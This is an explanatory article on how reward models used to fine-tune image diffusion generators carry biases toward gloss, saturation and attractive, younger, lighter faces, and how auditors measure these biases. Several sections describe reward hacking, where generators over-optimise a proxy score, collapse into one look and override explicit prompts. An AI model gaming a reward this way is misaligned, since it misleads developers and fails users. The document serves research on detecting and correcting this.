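# Reward-model bias and over-optimisation in fine-tuning image diffusion models: how to find it, measure it and correct it

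## How image generators are trained on a reward score

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX turn a written prompt into a picture. Developers first train them on large collections of captioned images from the web, so the generators reproduce what those collections contain, including much that users do not want. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) notes that training images often cut objects off at the border, while users mostly like centred subjects in focus. Many developers therefore add a second stage of training that uses a *reward model*, a network that scores an image, usually given its prompt, as a stand-in for human judgment. The generator produces images, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the generator's weights so that its next images score higher.

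This second stage can make generators follow prompts better and produce more attractive pictures. However, reward models tend to give higher scores to images with features that neither the prompt nor image quality requires, such as gloss, saturated colour or a certain type of face. Such a systematic preference is an *intrinsic bias*, and training pushes the generator towards the favoured features. With enough training, the outputs can come to share one look, whatever the user asked for. Researchers have responded by testing reward models before use, altering the reward, constraining the training and repairing the finished generator.

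### From random noise to an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program takes a clean image x₀ and blends it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here t counts the steps of corruption, and ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 (a clean image) to almost 0 (pure noise) as t grows. The network receives the blend, the step number and the caption, and learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise, removes part of the noise that the network predicts, and repeats this, typically for 40 or 50 steps. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) explains that Stable Diffusion does all of this on a compressed representation of the image, which takes less computation than working on pixels.

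Newer generators, including FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, use *flow matching*, which blends image and noise along a straight line, xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁, where x₀ is the image and x₁ is the noise. The network predicts the direction x₁ − x₀, and the sampler follows it backwards from noise to image. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes the diffusion and flow-matching samplers as a single rule: after some rescaling, the next state equals the current state plus the network's output times a step size. Work on reward training often calls both kinds of generator diffusion models.

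If someone runs one prompt many times, the base model (the generator before reward training) returns different compositions, palettes and faces, because each run starts from different noise. This variety is called *within-prompt diversity*. Reward training can easily reduce it, because a score computed from one image at a time doesn't reward differences between images.

### The reward models and what they learned from

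Most reward models learn from comparisons. People see two images made from the same prompt and pick one. If the network gives the images scores r₁ and r₂, the usual recipe reads the difference as a probability:

P(image 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Training then maximises the probability of the choices that people made. The loss doesn't include their reasons, so a vote for a picture because it has the right number of giraffes counts the same as a vote for a picture because it has the nicer sunset.

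The LAION aesthetic predictor is an exception because it learned from ratings of single images and ignores the prompt. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used it as a reward and noted that its highest-rated examples were mostly artworks. For *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), trained annotators rated each image for fit with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images. PickScore learned from choices that ordinary users made between generated pictures. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) introduced HPSv2, and a later release, HPSv2.1, has become a common training target. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduced its successor, which switched to a vision-language model, a network that processes text and images together.

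| Reward model | Underlying network | Training data | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Linear model on CLIP embeddings | 176,000 ratings on a scale of 1 to 10 | Black and colleagues |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 136,892 comparisons over 8,878 prompts | Xu and colleagues |
| PickScore | CLIP | About 584,000 comparisons | Ma and colleagues |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,090 choices over 433,760 image pairs | *Human Preference Score v2* |
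| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | 1.17 million comparisons | Ma and colleagues |

Like HPSv3, several other recent scorers are built on large multimodal language models. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) lists UnifiedReward among them. A scorer built on a newer network can still inherit an older scorer's biases. Ma and colleagues added real photographs to HPSv3's training data to mark the upper end of quality, and they chose the photographs that the LAION aesthetic predictor scored in the top 10% of each category. Any qualities that predictor overrates could therefore have entered HPSv3's training data.

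PickScore and HPSv2 take their scoring rule from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on captioned images. One network turns the prompt into a vector, the *text embedding* T. The other turns the picture into an *image embedding* I of the same length. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, times a constant s:

score = s · (I · T) / (‖I‖ ‖T‖)

CLIP is originally trained to give a picture and its caption embeddings that point in similar directions, so the cosine between them measures how well the two match. Fine-tuning on human choices then moves the embeddings of preferred pictures and their prompts closer together, so the same score reflects both content and taste. Suppose every text embedding gains a small component a along some direction g that encodes a glossy finish. The product I · T of the image and text embeddings then contains the term a · (I · g), and a glossier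 picture scores higher under every prompt, including a prompt for a pencil sketch. ImageReward and HPSv3 instead combine image and text features inside the network, and a small final network outputs the score.

On test comparisons, ImageReward picked the same image as the human annotators 65.1% of the time, compared with 54.8% for plain CLIP and 57.4% for the aesthetic predictor. Two annotators agreed with each other about 65% of the time, so ImageReward was roughly as reliable as one more annotator. That is reasonable for ranking generators, because random errors average out over many images. It is less adequate for training, because the generator can learn to exploit any error that consistently favours the same kind of image.

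### Two ways of training on a score

*Policy-gradient* methods use only the number that the reward model returns. Black and colleagues, with a method called DDPO, and Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, treated denoising as a chain of decisions. At each step the state consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the slightly cleaner image that comes next. The reward arrives only at the end, when the picture is complete. Because the sampler adds a little fresh noise at every step, each step has a probability that the algorithm can compute, and training pushes those probabilities up in proportion to the final reward r:

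∇J = E[ r(x₀, c) · Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ]

Here c is the prompt and J is the average reward. The reward can be any numerical measure, even the size of the compressed image file. When Black and colleagues used the aesthetic predictor's score as the reward, the generator shifted from naturalistic animal pictures to artistic drawings, which is consistent with the predictor's training data.

Most recent work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from language-model training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, and Xue and colleagues both adapted it to image generators in May 2025, and *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes explosive growth in the area since then. For each prompt the generator makes a group of G images (24 in Flow-GRPO), and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group. The result is the *advantage*:

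Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

If four images score 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.35, their advantages are about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The update makes the denoising steps that produced the last image more likely and those that produced the first two less likely. A clipping rule limits how far one update can usefully move any step's probability. The advantages would be the same if the gaps between the scores were ten times wider.

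A flow-matching model's sampler has no randomness once the starting noise is fixed, so it produces no alternative steps to compare. Both teams therefore add noise at each step and correct the step's direction to compensate, which leaves the overall distribution of images at every noise level unchanged. Liu and colleagues also found that they could train more than four times faster by using rough 10-step images in training and keeping the full 40 steps for actual use. The rough images show colour drift and blurred detail, but the algorithm only has to rank them against each other.

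*Reward-gradient* methods use the fact that the reward model is a neural network to compute how the score would change with a small change in the image. They then carry that information back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. ReFL, a method by Xu and colleagues, runs the sampler to a randomly chosen late step (between 30 and 40 out of 40), predicts the clean image from there, scores it and backpropagates through that one step. Xu and colleagues chose late steps because ImageReward gave uniformly low scores to predictions before step 15 and separated good images from bad ones only after about step 30.

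DRaFT, introduced in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023), scores the finished image and differentiates through the whole sampling chain or only its last few steps. Using only the last step was the most compute-efficient. On the aesthetic predictor, DRaFT reached high scores more than 200 times faster than DDPO, but the images improved at first and then collapsed into near-copies of one another, all with high scores. Prabhudesai and colleagues saw images collapse even more abruptly with AlignProp. When they backpropagated through every step, the generator produced the same image for every prompt within two passes over the training data, so they switched to a random number of steps to prevent this.

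### Over-optimisation and the KL penalty

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, give the failure a formal definition. Let J(π, R) be the average reward R that a generator π earns. Call the reward model's score R_proxy, the quality that people really care about R_true, and the base model π_ref. Training on the proxy is open to reward hacking if there is a generator π* such that

π* maximises J(π, R_proxy), and yet J(π*, R_true) < J(π_ref, R_true).

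The generator with the highest possible score is then worse than the one the developers started with. This is a strict criterion. Nobody can compute R_true, real training stops well short of the maximum, and quality can rise and then fall a long way before it drops below the base model's. In everyday use, *over-optimisation* means any training that keeps raising the score after real quality or variety has stopped improving. *Reward hacking* is the resulting behaviour, in which the generator gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward. The formula also does not measure variety, because it averages over single images. A generator that returned the same excellent picture every time for a given prompt could therefore score highest on both rewards. This loss of variety, in which the generator converges on the few looks its reward model scores highest, is called *preference mode collapse*.

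In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues at Pinterest (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 2 against ImageReward with five methods. ReFL reached the highest score, 1.29 against 0.85 for the team's own policy-gradient method, but human raters ranked ReFL fourth and the team's method first. Over-optimised images from ReFL were crowded with detail and fine-grained noise. The ranking compares the trained models with each other, so it does not establish that ReFL was worse than the base model.

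The standard safeguard is a *KL penalty*, which lowers the generator's training objective as its output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, normally the base model. Training then maximises J(π, R_proxy) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the generator produces more images that the base model would rarely produce. Fan and colleagues introduced the penalty in DPOK because they were concerned that a generator might overfit to the reward and lose skills it already had. They could not compute the divergence between the distributions of finished images directly, but they proved that it never exceeds the sum of the divergences at the individual denoising steps, which are easy to calculate. In flow-matching models, each of these is a weighted squared difference between the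 two networks' predictions. The penalty also slows learning and ties the generator to an imperfect base model, as He and colleagues point out. Xue and colleagues leave it out by default because they saw little difference, whereas Liu and colleagues found that training on PickScore without it pushed the outputs towards a single style.

Xue and colleagues also trained FLUX on HPSv2.1 alone. Its HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.304 to 0.372, but its score on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether objects, counts, colours and positions match the prompt, fell from 0.659 to 0.561. Training on the same reward raised the GenEval score of the much older Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 0.421 to 0.521, so the drop is not automatic. However, generators trained only on HPSv2.1 tended towards an unnatural finish that the team calls "oily".

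Suppose a user asks for a minimalist poster of one white cup on a pale background, in flat colours. The base model draws a plain cup shape on an empty page. After reward training, the same prompt might produce a glossy porcelain cup with hard highlights, rising steam, an amber background and a polished table that reflects the scene. The reward model scores the second picture higher.

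## Testing a reward model for preferences about colour, finish and style

The two cups differ in gloss, colour, lighting and clutter, so a developer cannot tell from their scores which of these the reward model favours. A *matched-pair audit* tests one property at a time. The developer edits that property, leaves the rest of the picture alone, and scores both versions under the same prompt. If the flat poster scores higher with 20% more saturation, and the same happens across a few hundred other pictures, the reward model favours saturated colour. The audit needs only the reward model and an image editor, so it can be run before training starts.

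Another test checks whether such a preference outweighs the prompt. The auditor writes a prompt for a deliberately unattractive picture, such as a blurred and underexposed photograph, then uses the reward model to score two images: one that follows the prompt and a clean one that does not. The image that follows the prompt should score higher, but HPSv3 usually gives it the lower score.

### Editing one property at a time

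The basic quantity is the change in score that an edit of strength d causes:

Δ(d) = r(edited image, prompt) − r(original image, prompt)

Editing a picture in both directions helps show why its score changes. If brightening it lowers the score, the reward model may favour darker pictures, or it may penalise any edit. Darkening the same picture would raise the score in the first case and lower it in the second.

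Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, applied this design to 210 real portrait photographs and four reward models, using the neutral prompt "a photo". Xu mainly studied skin tone, but the control edits are also relevant to colour and finish. These edits shifted the lightness of everything except the skin by up to 15 points in either direction, rotated the hues of the whole image by up to 30 degrees, and softened the image in two ways. In the table, a positive number is the average penalty for the edit, and a negative number means the edit raised the score.

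| Reward model | Background lightness | Hue rotation | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.436 |
| PickScore | 0.108 | 0.095 | −0.354 |
| ImageReward | 0.010 (could be zero) | −0.040 | 0.162 |
| HPSv2 | −0.002 | −0.004 | −0.013 |

PickScore gives higher scores to visibly softened photographs, which Xu calls a mild sign of reward hacking. HPSv2's scores hardly seem to change at all, and Xu describes the model as practically insensitive to small shifts in lightness. That description may understate its sensitivity, because HPSv2 scores normally fall within a very narrow range. Xue and colleagues' entire training run on FLUX raised its HPSv2.1 score by only 0.068. If Xu's HPSv2 figures use a similar scale, the 0.013 bonus for blur is about a fifth of that gain. It would be fairer to compare the bonus with the spread of scores among images that a generator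 makes from one prompt, since GRPO divides by that spread.

The choice of pictures also affects the result. The LAION predictor scored synthetic portraits clearly higher when the skin was darkened, but on real photographs the effect reversed and was 6.5 times smaller. Edits can also introduce flaws that affect the score. When Xu widened and narrowed the torsos in synthetic images, the scores fell as distortion increased (a correlation of −0.40) and were almost uncorrelated with body width (0.004).

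The most direct evidence on saturation comes from *Guidance Matters* (2026), which changed the saturation of 20 real photographs by several amounts each. For most photographs, the scores rose with saturation. A companion experiment varied the guidance scale, a sampler setting that pushes an image harder towards its prompt and tends to oversaturate it at high values. ImageReward's scores rose significantly in 14 of 20 cases in one experiment and 12 of 20 in the other. HPSv2 also favoured very strong guidance, even where image quality had started to suffer. The sample of photographs is small, but only their saturation was changed, which leaves little else to explain the rise in their scores.

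*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) uses similar controlled comparisons to study facial attractiveness, and *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) uses them to study demographic bias.

### Bright HPSv2, muted PickScore

In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested reward models by training generators on their choices and examining the resulting images. The task was inpainting, in which the generator fills in a masked part of an image. For each masked image, the generator made 16 candidates, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. The team then trained the generator on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred image more likely relative to the rejected one. They repeated this with nine reward models and two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill.

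In a comparison of samples by eye, HPSv2 appeared to favour bright lighting, vivid colours and complex, richly detailed compositions, while PickScore appeared to favour dim lighting, muted colours and simple compositions.

How much this mattered depended on the generator. BrushNet already makes vibrant images, and training on HPSv2's choices made them too bright and unnaturally vivid. On one benchmark, with GPT-4 as judge, BrushNet scored 79.4 before training, 79.9 after training on HPSv2's choices and 82.7 after training on PickScore's. FLUX.1 Fill makes plainer images, and it scored slightly higher after training on HPSv2's choices (84.7) than on PickScore's (84.2).

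The follow-up, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), adds numerical scores for brightness, composition and colour. With one generator, training on HPSv2 gave 79.2, 83.0 and 81.3, while training on PickScore gave 73.5, 75.0 and 70.6. With the other generator, the gaps were roughly one point or less. This dependence on the generator is a good reason to audit a reward model directly instead of inferring its preferences from a generator trained on it.

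*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) provides independent evidence of muted colours. It reports that a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore kept only 55% of the base model's colour energy, a measure of how much the colours in an image vary. The researchers also recoloured the base model's images to match the trained model's palette, which is close to a matched-pair audit. This recovered only 8% of the gain in PickScore, so most of the gain came from something other than the palette. The trained model's HPSv2.1 score also rose, by 0.041, so a generator can lose colour and still score higher on HPSv2.1 if other things improve.

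Other reports of colour bias are based on inspecting example images. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, which is not a diffusion model, on an HPS reward and saw that it produced vibrant, over-saturated pictures. *EditReward* (2025), which presents a reward model for image editing, reports that the model sometimes gives inflated scores to edits that people consider too bright or too saturated.

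The most specific claims have the least evidence. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) motivates its correction method, SRPO, by stating that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore purple images and ImageReward overexposed regions, but it gives no measurements of these preferences. Xu's hue test does not settle whether the colour claims are true, because its penalty averages over rotations in both directions. An easy way to check them would be to tint the same pictures towards red, purple and green by equal amounts and compare the scores.

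| Claim about colour | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward favours saturated colour | Photographs at several saturation levels, in *Guidance Matters* | Measured on the reward model, with a small sample |
| HPSv2 favours bright, vivid images | Attribute scores in *Follow-Your-Preference++*; samples judged by eye by Shen, Yuan and colleagues and Hong and colleagues | Measured on trained generators; very small with one of them |
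| PickScore favours muted colours | Colour energy in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* | Measured on a trained generator; recolouring explains 8% of the reward gain |
| EditReward favours bright, saturated edits | Examples in *EditReward* | Observed, not counted |
| HPSv2 favours red, PickScore purple, ImageReward overexposure | Statement by Shen, Li and colleagues | Asserted |

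### Does HPSv2 like or dislike detail?

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that reward models based on CLIP and BLIP mark down rich detail, which seems to contradict the inpainting result for HPSv2. Their reasoning starts from the way CLIP compares an image with a text. They approximate the score as

score ≈ shared / √(text × (shared + extra))

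where "text" is the information in the prompt, "shared" is the part of it that the image also contains, and "extra" is everything in the image that the prompt does not mention. Suppose the prompt holds 4 units of information and the image contains all of them. With 5 units of extra detail the score is 4/√(4 × 9), or 0.67. With 12 units it falls to 4/√(4 × 16), or 0.50, although the picture matches the prompt just as well. The formula is more of an analogy than a derivation, but it makes a testable prediction.

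To test it, the team had a language model enrich 800 prompts with style and detail. Six generators then made images from both versions of each prompt. For all six, the LAION aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, scored the images from the enriched prompts higher, while CLIP, BLIP, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 scored them lower. The size of the drop varied a lot. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, ImageReward's average fell from 0.188 to −0.078. HPSv2's average fell by 0.003 for that generator and by 0.001, the smallest difference the reported figures can show, for each of the other five.

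Another experiment by Ba and colleagues suggests the opposite. They paired an image that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had made from an enriched prompt with an older image that users had preferred in an earlier comparison. HPSv2 scored the richer image higher in 71.6% of pairs, PickScore in 75.4%, ImageReward in 58.0% and plain CLIP in 52.8%. The team always counted the richer image as the correct answer. But that image also came from a newer generator, so HPSv2 may have responded to better rendering rather than to detail.

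Much of this conflict comes from differences between the image sets. In the inpainting study, HPSv2 ranked candidates that one generator had made from one prompt. In the enriched-prompt test, the prompt's wording changed, so the images could differ in style and content as well as in detail.

The word "detail" also has several meanings. Xu's blur test is about sharpness, whereas Shen, Yuan and colleagues used the word to describe how busy a composition is. The findings for PickScore conflict too. Training on it gave simpler inpainting results, but when Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on it, they saw more detail along with distorted style and colour. The trained model's score for producing the requested colours fell from 0.80 to 0.74.

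None of these studies held the generator and prompt fixed while varying only texture or only the number of objects. Until a study does, there is little reason to believe that HPSv2 penalises detail itself. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that ImageReward and plain CLIP tend to give lower scores to images containing a lot that the prompt did not mention.

### When the prompt asks for an unattractive picture

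In *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how reward models score images when a prompt conflicts with common taste. They had a language model rewrite each of 300 ordinary image captions to ask for two to four qualities that rating guidelines class as bad, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. Generators made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. The reward models then scored both images under the rewritten prompt.

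A large vision-language model judged which image followed that prompt better, and the team removed ties. Its ratings agreed closely with human ratings (a weighted kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). HPSv3 picked the image that followed the prompt better only 38% of the time, compared with 57% for HPSv2.1, 76% for ImageReward and 85% for PickScore. BLIP and CLIP, which were not trained on human preferences, scored 97% and 91%, so the prompts were not too difficult for networks of this kind.

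In most of these pairs the right answer was the unbeautiful image, so a scorer that favoured ugly images would also do well. The area under the ROC curve corrects for this and gives the same order, from 0.89 for BLIP down to 0.39 for HPSv3, where 0.5 is chance.

The team's test of emotion comes closer to using matched pairs. They generated happy faces and used an image editor to make them angry, fearful or sad, trying to leave everything else unchanged. When the prompt described the negative emotion, HPSv3 gave the correct face the higher score 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so 96%, 79% and 95% of the time.

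Generated images might fail to show the requested flaws convincingly, so Guo and colleagues also used 2,928 real photographs posted on photography platforms, in which the photographers had used blur, grain or extreme exposure on purpose. A language model wrote two captions for each photograph, one describing its content and style and the other only its content. A generator made a clean image from the content-only caption. HPSv3 scored both pictures against the full caption and gave the clean image 5.90 points more on average, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15. For photographs that imitated degraded film, the gap was 13.2 points.

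These pairs are not matched, because the clean image differs from the photograph in composition and many small details. An image made from a caption may also match it more literally than the photograph does. However, HPSv3's developers used real photographs as examples of high quality, so a general bias against photographs is unlikely to explain the low scores. The gap was also largest where the requested style was furthest from a clean finish. The result is strong evidence that HPSv3 often scores a polished image higher than one that follows an explicit request.

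### Where the preferences come from

Shen, Li and colleagues blame low agreement among annotators, preference data from outdated generators, and coarse rating criteria. By their figures, agreement on the dataset behind HPSv2 was 59.7%, compared with the 50% expected if two people chose at random, and was even lower than among ImageReward's annotators.

Disagreement between raters only adds noise if their votes are evenly split, but even a slight lean introduces a bias. Suppose two images follow the prompt equally well, and 55% of raters choose the more saturated one. The score difference that best fits those votes is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The reward model learns to give the saturated image an extra 0.20 in every such comparison, even though 45% of raters chose the other image.

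Older data can have a similar effect. If most training images came from weak generators, sharp edges and strong contrast may have been reliable signs of a better picture. A reward model that learned to use these signs will keep rewarding them when every candidate is already clean. Newer votes do not solve everything, though. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators, and randomly altered brightness, contrast and saturation during training. When they fine-tuned generators with preference rewards, including this model and PickScore, they still saw a drift towards photorealism on prompts that asked for a cartoon.

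With coarse criteria, a single vote has to cover content, finish and mood. More detailed criteria help only if they take the prompt into account. Guo and colleagues took the "bad" qualities they requested from the labelling guidelines of VisionReward, a reward model that scores many properties separately. Those guidelines treat some legitimate artistic choices as faults.

A reward model's preferences also depend on who rated the images. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) traces the LAION predictor's preference for realism to photographs rated mainly by English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts. HPSv3's developers accepted only annotators who agreed with professional artists at least 80% of the time, and trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. This reduces noise but, as Guo and colleagues point out, it also discards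 the disagreements that would reveal unconventional tastes.

The underlying network's contribution to this bias is less clear. EditReward's developers suspect that their model's preference for vivid colour came from the vision-language model they started with. But in the tests by Guo and colleagues, plain CLIP and BLIP followed the unbeautiful prompts better than the preference-trained models did, which suggests that much of those models' bias came from the preference data. Developers could check this for any reward model by running the same audit on the network before and after preference training.

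### Is a majority taste a bias?

Reward models are supposed to learn what most people like, and this seems right for many ordinary requests. Someone who asks for "a dog on a beach" has said nothing about colour, and a pleasant default is better than a dull one. If most raters prefer brighter pictures, a generator that makes them is serving its users, and one could object that calling this a bias just substitutes the researcher's taste for theirs. Guo and colleagues accept that an average preference exists statistically and that these reward models do what their developers built them to do.

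The objection is much weaker when the prompt asks for something else. That most people like clean, cheerful pictures is no evidence that someone who asks for a grainy, miserable one wants it cleaned up. A model can also follow such requests and still produce attractive images by default. When Guo and colleagues switched from ordinary prompts to unbeautiful ones, the HPSv3 score of images from Google's Nano Banana, measured against the ordinary prompt, fell by 9.4 points. The score for a version of FLUX trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP fell by only 1.1, because its images stayed conventionally attractive. Image scores cannot establish the paper's further claim about people, that such generators push users themselves towards the majority's taste.

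An auditor can tell a default from a bias by scoring each matched pair under three prompts, one that doesn't mention the property, one that specifies it, and one that specifies its opposite. Suppose a reward model scores the more saturated image higher for "a dog on a beach". If it scores the paler image higher for "a faded pencil sketch of a dog", the preference for saturation is a default that the user can override. If it still scores the more saturated sketch higher, the preference is a bias, and training on those scores will push the generator away from what the user requested.

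## Testing a reward model for preferences about faces and people

A developer who adds 20% saturation to a picture knows exactly what changed, but edits to faces are harder to control. Software that makes a face more attractive may also make it younger, slimmer or smoother-skinned, and people disagree about what is attractive. Auditors have therefore supplemented matched pairs with rankings by human raters, scores for real photographs, and short optimisation runs that show which features change as the score rises.

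The preference for attractive faces is the best documented. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* traces it from human raters, through reward models, to generated images.

### How people rank faces

The researchers recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each participant ranked the faces in 20 sets of four, either by "image fidelity/quality" or by "aesthetic preference". The researchers told them that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. After ranking, participants rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

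The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set, which should be about equally realistic. For each participant, the team averaged the difference in attractiveness between the higher-ranked and lower-ranked photographs. People tended to favour the more attractive face under both the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic one (p = 0.0006), but the effect was weaker under the fidelity instruction (p = 0.028).

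One weakness is that participants rated the faces' attractiveness after ranking them. Someone who has just ranked a face first may rate it as attractive to be consistent. Ratings from a separate group would avoid this.

The p-values also don't measure how much attractiveness matters, but a simulated leaderboard gives a rough idea. The team used Elo ratings, which rank competitors by their wins and losses. When they matched unattractive photographs against attractive generated faces (average attractiveness ratings of 34 and 68), the generated faces finished 124 points ahead, which under the usual Elo formula means winning about two comparisons in three. When they matched more attractive photographs against less attractive generated faces (64 and 54), the photographs led by only 12 points overall, and under the fidelity instruction they finished 3 points behind. The researchers chose these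 match-ups to show that a leaderboard could be vulnerable and did not measure the error in a real one.

### The same preference in reward scores

To test reward models, the team used a Diffusion Autoencoder, a network that can strengthen or weaken one labelled attribute of a face. They took 100 CelebA-HQ portraits and changed each of 40 attributes by four random amounts, which gave 16,000 images. Seven scorers, including MPS, another reward model trained on human preferences, then rated every image with the caption "a photo of a face". For each attribute, the team calculated the correlation between the strength of the edit and the score.

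| Scorer | Correlation with attractiveness | Attribute with the strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Attractiveness |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractiveness |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractiveness |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractiveness |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | At most 0.31 | Blond hair (0.37) |
| CLIP | At most 0.27 | Heavy makeup (−0.33) |

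Only upper limits are known for the last two scorers because attractiveness was not among their five strongest attributes. PickScore and HPSv2.1 are built on CLIP, but plain CLIP lacks their strong preference for attractiveness, so the preference probably came from training on human choices.

These correlations measure how consistently the score rises with the edit, not how much it rises. They also don't prove that attractiveness itself raises the score. The edits follow CelebA's "attractive" label, which may overlap with other traits that correlate with the scores, such as youth (0.56 for PickScore) and the label "chubby" (−0.58 for HPSv2.1). The editing network may also draw attractive faces more cleanly if it saw more of them in training.

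The team also tested real photographs, which avoid flaws introduced by editing. They focused on HPSv3 because most of the other reward models were trained only on generated images. HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with both the human beauty ratings in SCUT-FBP5500, a dataset of face photographs, and the attractiveness label in CelebA-HQ. The team then ran a LASSO regression, which drops weaker predictors as a penalty increases. Attractiveness remained a predictor up to a penalty of 0.63, while the next attribute, wearing a hat, dropped out at 0.25. Flaws in the edits therefore can't explain the whole preference. Better lighting or styling might still explain part of it, since the photographs differed in more than the face.

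The correlations also depend on the caption. When a language model wrote a specific caption for each edited face, they generally fell, and ImageReward's disappeared. They were also lower when the team scored faces from five generators under the prompts that had produced them. Before the team corrected the scores, the correlations with predicted attractiveness ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 across the four most affected reward models. The figure of 0.68 comes from a test with a generic caption, where little besides the edited attribute varied.

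### Raising the score to see what changes

A matched-pair audit can only find preferences that the auditor thought to test. An *optimisation probe* instead raises the score directly, and the auditor looks at what happens to the picture. A method called ReNO does this without retraining the generator. It uses a generator that makes an image in one step, and repeatedly adjusts the starting noise ε:

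ε ← ε + η · ∇[ K(ε) + λ · R(G(ε, p), p) ]

Here G(ε, p) is the image that the generator makes from the noise ε and the prompt p, and R is its reward score. K keeps the noise close to ordinary random noise, λ sets the weight of the reward, and η is the step size.

The attractiveness study used ReNO to raise the HPSv2.1 scores of images made from the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", optimising 5,000 images from each of three generators. After 20 steps, the average predicted attractiveness of faces from one generator, PixArt-α, had risen from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale of 0 to 1. Their HPSv2.1 score had risen from 0.284 to 0.348, even though the images had moved away from the prompt's explicit request. For SDXL-Turbo, predicted attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

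The team also ran 50 steps on 100 PixArt-α images for each of three prompts: an unattractive face, an attractive face and simply a face. Predicted attractiveness rose for all three prompts. Across the 300 images, a second classifier recorded 61 changes from male to female and 3 from female to male. Nearly all changes in age were towards younger faces.

These measurements depend on classifiers. The attractiveness classifier was trained on human ratings of real photographs and matched CelebA's label 81% of the time. It may respond to smooth skin, makeup or soft lighting, so a glossier finish could raise its prediction even if the shape of the face stayed the same. Smooth skin could also make the second classifier's age estimates too low. Human ratings of a few hundred faces before and after optimisation would show how much of the change people see.

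### From noise optimisation to fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may exploit different features from noise optimisation, because it has to find changes to the generator's weights that raise scores across many images, rather than adjusting each image separately. The same team therefore fine-tuned two generators, using AlignProp to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and DRaFT to train a generator of celebrity faces on PickScore. They generated 5,000 images after each of three training epochs, and predicted attractiveness tended to rise in both runs. With DRaFT, they also compared 1,000 images made from the same random seeds before and after training. The faces became younger and more feminine, and non-White faces often became White.

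This is better evidence of cause than a correlation, because training on the reward changed the images, but it doesn't isolate attractiveness as the feature being rewarded. The trained generators also produced fewer visual flaws, and the classifier may rate malformed faces as unattractive. One control would be to repeat the training with a similar reward model whose scores don't depend on attractiveness.

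In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct causal test of how a reward model's gender preference affects a video generator. They trained one reward model to prefer images of men and another to prefer images of women, using pairs matched for activity and ethnic group. They then fine-tuned the same generator separately with each of five reward models: these two, HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore. The test prompts named an activity and an ethnic group but no gender. Three vision-language models labelled the people in the videos, and their gender labels had a correlation of 0.89 with human labels.

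The score gap in the table is the average score for men minus the average for women, in standard deviations. The percentages are derived from the team's measure of gender balance.

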